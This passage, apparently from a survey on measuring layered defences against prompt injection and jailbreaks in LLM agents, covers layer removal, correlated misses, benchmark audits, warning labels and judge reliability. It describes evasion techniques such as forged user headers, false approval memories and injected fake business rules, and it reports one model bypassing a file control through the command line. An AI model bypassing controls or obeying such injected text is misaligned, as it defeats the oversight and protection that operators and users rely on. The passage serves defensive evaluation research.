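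Testing every combination of layers gives the most information about them. He's thesis tested all eight combinations of three layers, running each three times. On attacked questions, with refusals counted as wrong answers, the document filter raised accuracy by 43.5 percentage points on its own but by only 14.8 points alongside the checker, so its contribution depended on whether the checker was present. The number of combinations doubles with each added layer, so a system with six layers would need 64 configurations.

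An input detector is easy to test alone because testers can give it labelled text without running an agent. A detector of actions needs actions to judge, so testers may have to write malicious tool calls themselves if the model refuses to produce them. A detector that does well alone may still not affect the full system's results. Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% of the attacks in an independent set of prompts, but replacing Barbican's classifier with it left Barbican's catch rate on that set at 31.2%.

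He's tests of adaptive attacks show why a layer needs to be tested in isolation and why that is not always enough. With all layers on, the document filter removed every planted passage before it reached the model, so the test of an attack designed to evade the checker "had nothing to read". In a second test, which used the checker alone, the adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one. But the checker refused almost everything, and only 17 of 213 adaptive attempts received an answer, so the refusals masked any difference between the two attacks.

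**Attacks outside the filter's reach.** Testers can instead leave every control on and choose attacks that the filter cannot stop, such as a false report or a message to a permitted address. In the worked example, 4 of 40 such attacks succeed against the better detector and 36 of 40 against the worse one. This method also suits hosted products whose controls an outsider cannot switch off. But a detector's performance on one kind of attack may not carry over to another, as PIGuard's uneven results across benchmarks showed.

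The most informative combination is probably an observe-only run in an isolated environment, followed by attacks that the filter cannot block, with every control on. The observe-only run shows what the filter normally masks. The attacks then test whether the detector changes the outcome.

### Does a detector behind a complete filter matter?

A defender of fixed controls could object that masking is harmless because, if the filter blocks every attack, users are equally safe with a good detector or a bad one, and the developers don't need to measure the detector.

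The objection is sound if the filter is complete, because a detector then adds delay, running costs and false alarms without preventing any harm. Barbican's faulty classifier would have made 12 more correct decisions in the test if it had always answered "malicious". It would be sensible to remove such a detector, but the developers would first need to know that it has no effect.

A score of 100% on a test set does not prove that a filter is complete. Narisetty and colleagues reviewed controls that operate outside the model and concluded that most restrict actions well but handle data theft and hidden channels poorly. In He's work, the document filter kept every planted passage out of the text it screened, so its own records would have shown perfect performance, yet the attack still succeeded on 5 of 216 queries. The system had already copied false claims from the planted documents into the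 descriptions in its knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and no layer checked those descriptions.

A filter that is complete today can also develop a gap, as Salesforce's allowlist did when a domain registration lapsed. In the worked example, under the original allowlist, the better detector prevents 32 more successful attacks per 1,000 than the worse one, and 176 more after somebody widens the allowlist. If the chance of such a change is 10%, the expected difference is about 46 attacks per 1,000 (0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 176). Even if the allowlist never changes, the difference is still 32, because it comes entirely from harm that never passes through the filter.

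The case for ignoring the detector is therefore strongest when an agent can do harm only through outgoing requests and has a short allowlist that rarely changes. For that agent, time spent checking the allowlist would probably reduce risk more than time spent improving the detector. An agent that can also edit records, make payments or write reports needs a working detector, and tests limited to unlisted destinations cannot show whether the detector works.

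## Whether layers fail on the same attacks

A detector adds protection to an egress filter only if it catches attacks that the filter lets through. Two layers that each have excellent scores may therefore add little to each other if they miss the same attacks. The usual argument for layering assumes that layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this assumption allows designers to multiply the layers' miss rates. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%.

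### The formula for two layers

Suppose two layers examine the same attacks and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The share that both miss is exactly:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch attacks the other misses. Multiplying the miss rates gives only the first term.

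If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of attacks. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 4.5 percentage points (0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9)), so both layers miss 5.5% of attacks, over five times as many as if their misses were independent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Attacks that both layers miss | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
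|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even when the layers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the added layer nearly halves the number of successful attacks. Correlation reduces the benefit of layering, but removes it only when the layers fail on exactly the same attacks.

The correlation between two layers' misses cannot reach 1 when their miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other 50%, the highest possible correlation is only 0.33. At that value, the weaker layer contributes nothing because it misses every attack that the stronger one misses.

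### Why misses coincide

Software reliability engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. They hoped that if two teams wrote separate versions of a program, and each version failed once in a thousand uses, both would fail on the same use only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that real versions failed together far more often than that, although pairs were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

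Their explanation applies even to layers that have no influence on each other. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that layer A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for layer B. Assume that on any given attack the two layers fail independently. The probability that both miss the next, unknown attack is then:

Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B.

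For example, suppose 80% of attacks are crude and 20% are disguised, and a designer who already has layer A is choosing whether to add B or C.

| Layer | Crude attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | All attacks missed | Missed jointly with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 42% | 10% | – |
| B | 2% | 42% | 10% | 3.6% |
| C | 12% | 2% | 10% | 0.4% |

All three layers have the same overall miss rate, but A and C together miss far fewer attacks than A and B do. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors by category of attack. They argue that keeping layers separate gives independent failures at best, while choosing layers for their known strengths and weaknesses can do better. The joint miss rate also depends on the mix of attacks, which the attacker controls. If every attack were disguised, A and B would both miss 17.6% of them.

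Research on combining classifiers developed many ways to measure such overlap. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten, including the correlation ρ and the double-fault measure, which is the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. They came to doubt that diversity measures were much use for building teams of classifiers. In one of their examples, a measure gives its highest diversity score both to a team whose majority vote is always right and to one whose majority vote is always wrong. Security layers usually work by veto, so one block is enough to stop an attack. For two such layers tested on attacks, the double-fault measure is the joint miss rate, a direct meaning that most of the other measures lack.

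### Three different quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards without measuring whether the safeguards fail on different inputs. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training, using jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. They then repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily.

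They argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Same request.** The attacker prepares a separate prompt against each safeguard, and the researchers check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- **Same input.** Both safeguards receive an identical prompt. The two-layer formula describes this case.
- **Assembled stack.** The attacker works against the complete pipeline, as a real attacker would.

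Whether two layers fail on the same requests, whether they fail on the same prompts, and how the full stack performs need to be measured separately. A prompt designed to pass a filter for improbable text has to be fluent, but fluency does not help it pass a classifier that judges meaning. Two layers can therefore both fail on the same request without failing on the same prompt. Testing each layer on identical prompts also does not establish how the full stack will perform. A single prompt has to get past every layer at once, which may be harder than beating each one separately. But some layers change the prompt or the model's response, so later layers receive input they were not tested on individually.

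### How the safeguards performed

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two automated attacks, each adapted to the safeguard it faced. The first searched combinations of stock sentences and tested a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The second used an LLM to rewrite the request based on the target's replies and tested a median of 24. The table gives the success rates on Vicuna over three runs of each attack.

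| Safeguard | How it works | Sentence search | LLM rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the chat model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the chat model's internal activations | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same nearer the input | 75% | 21% |
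| Refusal-priming prompt | Uses a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses with a separate LLM | 3% | 19% |

The guard model cut the sentence search's success rate from 74% to 3%, and no other safeguard made a large difference against that attack. The guard made little difference to the rewriting attack, which succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% of the time against the guard, with a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard flagged the stock sentences as a jailbreak but accepted requests that the LLM had reworded to sound harmless. The refusal-priming prompt was useless against the sentence search but was the most effective safeguard against rewriting, so a designer who tested only one attack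 would have picked the wrong safeguard for the other.

### Failures on the same requests

Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so any two safeguards will show some agreement. To find out how much, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the sentence search three times against the undefended model. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. No safeguard was present, so this agreement came from the requests and the attack.

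Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. No pair was distinguishable from two attacks on a model with no safeguards. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, because the guard blocked nearly everything and left little variation to correlate.

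The safeguards are still not independent, since a correlation of about 0.6 is far from zero. But the experiment does not show that they fail together because they are similar. Differences in how difficult the requests are to block explain most of the overlap, as expected from Littlewood and Strigini's equation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

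### Failures on the same prompts

The researchers next collected 800 prompts from all the searches in one run and tested every safeguard on each of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. Their results had a correlation of exactly 1, but they also matched those of the undefended model perfectly, so the correlation is not evidence of a shared blind spot. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

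A high correlation can therefore mean that two layers share a weakness or that both are doing nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison to tell these cases apart. They had set the thresholded safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, so the inactivity is due partly to those settings and partly to the methods.

A layer can also block many prompts yet add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and outcomes with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

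### Attacking the assembled stack

The sentence search succeeded on 2.3% of requests with all seven safeguards in place and on 3.0% with the guard model alone. So few attacks succeeded that the test could not show what the other six safeguards contributed, another case of masking. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six together.

| Figure for the six safeguards | Attack success rate |
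|---|---|
| Product of their individual success rates | 14% |
| Requests that succeeded against all six separately | 47.3% |
| Assembled stack, measured | 57.3% |
| Best single safeguard, measured | 64.7% |

Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates would have given a badly wrong estimate of the stack's strength. Counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard in separate tests was much more accurate because it allowed for overlap, but it still overestimated the stack. It predicted a 17-point improvement over the best single safeguard, while the actual improvement was 7 points. None of the four assembled pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

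Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Chance in the attack could also explain much of it. If two runs against the undefended model each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, the two-layer formula predicts that both will succeed on about 67% of requests. Requiring success in two separate runs lowers the estimate by 7 points even with no safeguards. The gaps for the four assembled pairs were 7 to 9 points.

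Interaction is a better explanation for the results on harmless prompts, where no search introduced chance. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard caused a refusal on 60. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. On another 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone.

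Overlap between layers reduces the total number of false refusals. Based on separate tests, the safeguards' combined false refusal rate would have been 81% rather than 60% if they had erred independently. A layer chosen because it differs from the others may therefore catch more attacks but also reject legitimate requests that the others would have allowed.

### How far the jailbreak results apply to agents

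The study covers single-message jailbreaks against small, older chat models. The models had no tools, nobody planted instructions in outside content, and none of the safeguards checked an action. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that their results do not establish the same pattern for prompt injection or frontier models.

Their method also needs attacks that often succeed. On Llama 2, the sentence search succeeded on only about 15% of requests with no safeguard, and the correlation between runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504, too unstable to serve as a baseline. Even so, the six-safeguard stack again did worse than expected, with an attack success rate of 6.3% instead of the predicted 1.3%. Current agents that resist most injections would pose the same difficulty, and Alotaibi and Ahmed regard measuring the overlap between strong safeguards as an open problem.

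### Should an egress filter and a detector overlap less?

There is good reason to expect so. Most of the seven safeguards judged the wording of a prompt or the chat model's reaction to it, whereas wording does not affect an egress filter that checks destinations. The closest evidence is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a single-author study of fixed rules and LLM judges that review an agent's proposed actions. The rules were 174 text patterns, and the judges included GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. The test had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

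| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Correlation implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | about 0 |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. This number is ln(P) ÷ ln(g), where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges together give as much protection as 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge give as much as 2.1.

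A layer's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it added to the stack. Yang counted the dangerous actions that a stack of three judges missed but an added layer caught, summed over the four possible stacks. When referrals to a human counted as misses, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because the judges already stopped everything the new rules caught. A crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own still added 9 catches. When referrals counted as catches, the rules' lead over a fourth judge narrowed to 31 against 21, so their advantage depends partly on whether someone reviews the referrals.

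These results favour combining different mechanisms, but they do not settle whether the same holds for an egress filter. Yang's rules match the text of an action, whereas an egress filter enforces a list of destinations. Developers had also tuned or patched the rules on two of the three sets of test actions, and on the third the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. On another group's test set, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible. No attacker adapted to the layers in any of the tests.

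The overlap between an egress filter and a detector is easier to analyse by category of attack. The filter's allowlist stops every attack within its reach and none beyond it, so the joint miss rate is the share of attacks beyond the filter's reach multiplied by the detector's miss rate on those attacks. Suppose 20% of attacks are beyond the filter's reach and the detector misses 10% of all attacks.

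| Detector's misses on attacks the filter stops | Detector's misses on attacks beyond the filter's reach | Joint miss rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 8% | 0.5 |

The bottom row is plausible because attacks that use permitted routes often look like ordinary business. One example is the disguised bill that got past PIGuard in AutoDojo, where the payment would have gone through the user's own bank. Two controls can both accept such an attack even if they work in technically unrelated ways.

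An attacker who knows about both controls will concentrate on such attacks, and in the bottom row 40% of them would succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with reliability engineering fails here, because reliability models assume a fixed distribution of demands, while an attacker can choose attacks that exploit whatever the layers share. Low correlation between failures on a general set of attacks therefore overstates how well the same layers would work against an adaptive attacker.

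### Composed and measured results for one agent

Aljumaily and colleagues report both a composed and a measured result for the same design, which combines their strictest rules with marking of outside content and a detector. For the composed result, they measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B obeyed an injected tool call in a summarisation task, then simulated the rest of the system. They had not yet measured a detector, so they assumed one that catches 60% of attacks of every kind. For the measured result, they later ran the complete stack on two real models, using each model as its own detector.

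The table gives attack success rates after one attempt and after ten for an attacker who uses the most effective of several fixed wordings. The ten-attempt figures for the real models are calculated from the success rate on each task.

| Defence | Composed | Real runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Real runs, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking and detector | 18.6%, then 86.5% | 21%, then 38% | 0%, then 0% |
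| Strictest rules | 4.2%, then 7.7% | 4%, then 8% | 8%, then 8% |
| All of these | 1.5%, then 6.6% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

The calculated attack success rate of 1.5% for the combined layers is close to a simple product. The rules alone let 4.2% of attacks succeed, and a detector that misses 40% of those would leave about 1.7%. Marking accounts for the remaining difference. Because the simulated detector had the same catch rate for every attack, the calculation could not have shown whether the detector and the rules tend to miss the same attacks.

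Here the composed figures were too pessimistic, unlike those for the jailbreak safeguards. The simulation assumed that each attempt had a 40% chance of getting past the detector, whereas a real detector stopped every attack on the larger model. The simulation also treated each retry as independent, so an attacker with ten attempts usually beat both marking and the detector. In the real runs, success depended heavily on the task, and retrying didn't help on tasks where the attack never worked. Assuming that attempts are independent therefore makes a defence look weaker than it is, although assuming that layers are independent tends to have the opposite effect.

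The measured attack success rate of zero is also weaker evidence than it appears. Besides being fixed, the attacks mostly involved tasks on which the strictest rules alone had stopped everything, so they show little about whether the detector stops attacks that the rules miss. Only the task with the false status report tests this. It had about 12 episodes per model, and no successes in 12 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%. The extra layers also reduced the smaller model's completion rate on legitimate tasks, from 71% with the rules alone to 44% with the full stack.

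## Whether a stopped attack can be credited to the right layer

An attack success rate of zero shows that no attack succeeded during a test, but not why. A layer deserves credit only if the attack reached it and would have gone further without it. The rate can also be zero for several other reasons.

| Why no harm occurred | What deserves credit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The test software never planted the malicious text | Nothing, because no attack took place | The exact location of the planted text |
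| The agent never opened the content | Nothing that would hold on another task | A record of the tool call that returned the text |
| The agent read the text and carried on with its task | Unclear | The agent's reasoning and later actions |
| The agent tried to comply but lacked the skill | Nothing that a more capable model would keep | Results on simple, harmless tasks |
| An unrelated error ended the run | Nothing | Error messages |
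| The model refused | The model, perhaps with help from a label | The reply and the full context behind it |
| A control blocked the action | That control | A log entry naming the control |

### Four faults in one benchmark

Shaw audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and the software that ran it, and found four faults that each produced a believable but wrong number.

The software planted an attack only when a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases. With any other wording, it planted nothing and raised no error. 39 of the 43 attacks therefore never reached the agent, but the software still ran and counted all 43. The agent instead saw the default content of a shared test environment, so the results mostly measured one crude injection repeated dozens of times.

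The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even though many legitimate tasks needed the same tool. An agent that ran the user's database query and ignored the attacker's therefore counted as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by checking each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. The original rule had misclassified 53 runs, and correcting them lowered the success rate from 21.7% to 1.2%.

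The third fault made defences look more obstructive than they were. All the tasks shared a few emails, a few files and one database table, so legitimate requests often failed because a file didn't exist. The benchmark counted these failures as false rejections by the defence. Separating them out lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7% over 282 legitimate runs. One model, gemma4:12b, made valid tool calls on all ten trivial tasks in a suitable environment, although the benchmark had given it a false-rejection rate of 100%, which suggested it could not use tools. Another model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, failed all ten, and Shaw calls its security unmeasurable rather than good.

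Finally, the software saved only overall percentages. Without a record of individual runs, nobody could have discovered the other three faults from the results.

Shaw's replacement software checks each scenario before it runs. Every scenario has its own mailbox, files and database, and must give the exact address of the planted text. The software stops if that address doesn't exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent to open that content, or if the attacker's goal requires a tool the agent doesn't have. An attack counts as successful only when a single executed call matches both the tool and the arguments in the attacker's goal. The software saves every call, its result and the name of any layer that blocked it.

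The correction for false rejections is incomplete, because agents with no defence still have false rejection rates of 7.7% and 8.3% under the new software. The increase over the undefended rate is therefore a safer measure of the false rejections a defence causes than the rate itself.

The largest correction concerned llama3.1:8b, whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 0%. The new records show that the agent opened the malicious content in 41 of 43 attacks and completed the user's part of the task 72% of the time, so the 0% can't be explained by the agent rarely seeing the attacks or being generally unable to complete tasks. The records don't show that the model is safe. The new test also replaced a crude injection with subtler, multi-step ones, so the two figures reflect different attacks as well as different scoring rules. Shaw audited only one benchmark, and nobody knows how common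 these faults are in others.

### Exposure to the attack

Testers can separate undelivered attacks from resisted ones by measuring exposure, the share of runs in which the malicious text enters the model's context. The attack success rate is then a product of three shares:

ASR = exposed runs ÷ all runs × runs in which the model complies ÷ exposed runs × successful runs ÷ runs in which the model complies

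An agent that opens the malicious content in half of its runs and always obeys it has the same attack success rate (ASR) as one that always opens it and obeys half the time. If a task forced both agents to read the content, the attack would succeed twice as often against the first.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked injected text through multi-agent systems, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Wang put a unique token in the text and followed it through 950 runs on five frontier models, recording whether the text reached an agent (exposure), whether it persisted, whether an agent relayed it and whether an agent executed the instruction. Exposure was 100% for every model, so Wang concludes that the models' safety differed only in what happened after the text entered the context.

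The intermediate stages matter because an attack can spread before anything stops it. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, points out that an overall attack success rate counts an attack stopped at entry the same as one that passes through several agents before a control blocks it. In the second case, the earlier agents should not be credited with the block and may still hold the malicious text.

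### Ignoring an instruction and refusing it

Once the model has read an injected instruction, it can either reject it or never act on it, which *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calls principled rejection and incidental bypass. In principled rejection, the agent's reasoning identifies the instruction as illegitimate. In incidental bypass, the agent passes over the instruction because it is unrelated to the agent's current task. Safety training strengthens principled rejection. Incidental bypass depends on how irrelevant the injection looks, and an attacker can make the injection look relevant by rewriting it to fit the task.

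Task length may affect how often an agent skips an injection. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports an attack on Qwen3-235B that succeeded in 96.2% of AgentDojo's Slack cases but only 32.5% of its workspace cases. It suggests that longer workspace tasks give the agent more chances to skip the injection. If so, the lower workspace rate is not evidence that the model recognises attacks better there.

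Models may ignore most failed injections rather than refuse them. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) cites this finding from *Ignored, not refused* (Zarif and colleagues, 2026), a study of small agents. *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, reports 14 reviewed runs in which the agent explicitly recognised the attack, 13 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but does not present these counts as estimates of how often recognition occurs.

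*INFUSE* also shows why a stopped task can be a success for the attacker. Injected text may pose as a business rule that forbids the work, and if the agent believes it and stops, the run looks like a cautious refusal. Missing permissions and software errors can also end a run without the agent recognizing an attack.

Testers can record these outcomes separately. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 injections found on GitHub against five models. Four models never carried out an injected instruction, and gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest, complied with 8 of the 43. The researchers distinguished a model that returned no answer from one that pointed out the injection. An operator learns of the planted attack only from the second response.

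Sorting failed attacks into categories can still credit the wrong layer. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories, used an LLM to sort failed attacks into refused, ignored, accepted but not stored, and ambiguous. It counted a run as a refusal when a content filter removed the model's reply, which credits the model instead of the filter.

An agent's own explanation for stopping may also be wrong. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a test for this that uses 30 harmless requests and tools that fail silently, returning an empty or incomplete result with a success code. If the agent then says it stopped for safety reasons, the tester can treat that explanation as suspect because the tool had failed. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) requires more than the absence of harm to count an agent as having resisted an attack. Its LLM judge looks for reasoning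 that explicitly considered the injected text, then records whether the agent called it manipulation or referred the conflict to the user. The judge records blocks by other defences separately. This method works only when testers can see the agent's reasoning and have grounds to trust it.

### Refusals that depend on a label

Even when the model itself refuses an attack, the refusal can depend on an earlier layer. Hermes, for example, attaches a warning to messages from other agents that the sender is untrusted. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han replaced this warning with neutral wording and repeated an attack that DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused every time. The attack then succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. Han had used four outcome classes and credited all the original refusals to the model, although more than half apparently depended on the warning.

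Han then tested warnings on two other channels through which malicious content can enter the context.

| Source of the malicious content | ASR without the warning | ASR with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Malicious tool already installed | 95% | 0% |
| Memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

These effects are probably larger than usual. Han chose this attack and model because their results differed most between Hermes and the other front ends, and each figure comes from only 20 runs.

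Testers can't credit the label alone either, because it works only if the model follows it. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han gave five models the same strong warning. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max refused every attack that did not include a forged header, but Kimi K2.7 Code failed to refuse 61.7% of them. A recording can show that an attack stopped at the model, but to find out why, testers have to change one layer and keep the others the same, as in the layer-removal tests described earlier.

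The same study added Hermes's warning to OpenClaw and Claude Code and compared it with a weaker label that only marked the message as coming from another agent. Each number in this table covers 100 runs.

| Front end | ASR, no label | ASR, weak label | ASR, strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Claude Code | 68% | 32% | 2% |

However, Han ran the unlabelled tests at a different time, and their results had changed since the first paper, in which the same attack succeeded in 35% of runs on OpenClaw and 57% on Claude Code. To check whether timing explained the benefit, Han alternated unlabelled and weakly labelled runs within a single day. The weak label again lowered the success rate, from 83.3% to 76.7% on OpenClaw and from 63.3% to 50.0% on Claude Code, but neither fall was statistically significant with 30 runs per condition. Some of the larger reductions in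 the table may reflect unannounced changes to the models or the test environment. The one-day test did not include the strong warning.

An attacker can weaken the warning by adding a false header that claims the message came directly from the user. This raised the share of attacks the model did not refuse from 13% to 52% on Claude Code and from 34% to 52% on Hermes. On OpenClaw the share fell from 28% to 23%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memory had a larger effect. In four configurations using DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of attacks not refused was 40.0% with no relevant memory, 81.2% when the agent remembered a similar task succeeding, and 6.2% when it remembered one failing.

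Han's tests on legitimate tasks separate where a task stops from why it stops. Another agent asked Claude Code to register a harmless calculator tool, with and without the strong warning attached to its message.

| Model | Completed without the warning | Completed with the warning | Where the failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 15% | A control on sensitive files |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 0% | The model's own refusal |
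| MiniMax-M3 | 100% | 100% | None stopped |

The warning caused both drops, but someone reading a log would attribute the first to the file control and the second to the model. MiniMax-M3 sometimes used the command line to get around the same file control.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, studied a single agent with an already installed malicious tool that an ordinary user request could trigger. One label told the agent to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to avoid the tool if it couldn't read the code. This label cut the share of attacks the agent did not refuse from 90.6% to 9.4%. A placeholder of equal length did almost nothing, so the effect came from the instruction, not the extra text. A false memory that the user had approved the tool raised the share again, to 61.7%.

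The same paper gives another reason to distrust a low ASR. When the user's task required the malicious tool, the label greatly reduced the number of attacks that achieved their goal, but 76.1% of runs still leaked data locally. A tester who checked only whether data had reached the attacker would have given the label too much credit. All three papers on these labels are by Han, and no independent researchers have confirmed the results yet.

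### The reliability of the judge

The breakdown by layer also depends on who classifies the runs. In the original 900-run experiment, an AI agent judged each run twice. The two rounds agreed on 806 runs (89.6%), and people decided the other 94. Han also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Han's value was 0.8457, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about a third of the runs.

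A judge that gives the same verdicts in two rounds is consistent, but it may still be wrong. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends comparing an LLM judge with human labels on a sample of cases. Han did this with 90 runs before choosing the judge. The chosen judge matched the human labels 93.9% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.899, and classified every successful attack correctly. All its errors therefore involved failed attacks, which makes the ASR more reliable than the division of credit among layers. People reviewed only the runs on which the two rounds differed, so any mistake the judge made in both rounds remained in the results.

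The boundary between partial execution and interception is especially uncertain. In *The Envelope Layer*, the judge's two rounds agreed on 92.4% of 1,200 runs, but Han had changed the definitions since the first experiment and now counted a failed attempt to register a tool as an interception. The share of partly executed attacks fell from 13.78% in the first experiment to 1.4%, and the share of interceptions rose from 9.11% to 19.5%. The new definitions may explain only part of the change, because the second study used only one of the original three attacks. Two of its 17 "partly executed" runs were actually login failures at the model's provider.

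### Conditions for comparing two success rates

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may measure different things even when testers have classified every run correctly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity. Comparing two ASRs is meaningful only if both estimate the same quantity and both estimates are valid. The paper is about jailbreaks, but the same conditions apply to agents.

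Two studies' attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if both combine repeated attempts in the same way. Success@N counts an attack as successful if at least one of N attempts works, so it rises with N. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires an attack to keep succeeding when testers repeat it, so the ASR can drop sharply as the number of repetitions rises from one to ten, even if the attack stays the same. Matching the number of attempts may still not make a comparison fair, because two attacks can use very different amounts of computation to produce the same number of responses (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026).

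The tested goals must also represent the population the claim is about. In the AgentDojo results for Qwen3-235B, the unweighted average of the success rates in the four applications is 75%. The overall rate is about 55%, because the workspace application supplied 560 of the 949 trials and had the lowest success rate. Testers should report each application separately, as *Will the User Ever Know?* recommends.

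The third condition is that the judge's decision matches the intended definition of success in both studies. The benchmark Shaw audited failed this condition because it counted any use of a shared tool as a successful attack. Two judges with different error rates can also make equally effective defences appear to differ.

Researchers often leave these choices unclear. The survey of multi-agent security found that 13 of 44 works calculated an ASR in their own tests, with varying units and definitions of success. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* recommends more specific names, such as per-message ASR or per-run ASR. Han cites *Attack success rate is not a number* by Pathade, Pawar and Patil (2026) for the view that ASR is a family of measures that are not comparable across papers. As early as 2024, *InjecAgent* reported two versions, ASR-valid and ASR-all, which differ in whether the denominator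 includes runs with unusable output.

### How many attacks a test needs

A fair comparison also needs enough attacks. The usual test for a difference between two rates has a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of attacks required in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

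Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. Shaw calculates that detecting a fall from 60% to 35% takes 62 attacks per condition. The required number is much larger for agents that already resist most attacks.

| Fall in ASR | Attacks needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 60% to 35% | 62 |
| 30% to 15% | 121 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,319 |

Shaw's own set of 43 attacks was therefore too small to rank defences for a model that resisted 42 of them without any defence. Han estimates that 20 runs per condition can detect a difference of about 43 percentage points, and 100 runs can detect a difference of about 19. Twenty runs are enough to detect the 60-point effect of the neutral wording, but not most differences between combinations of model and front end.

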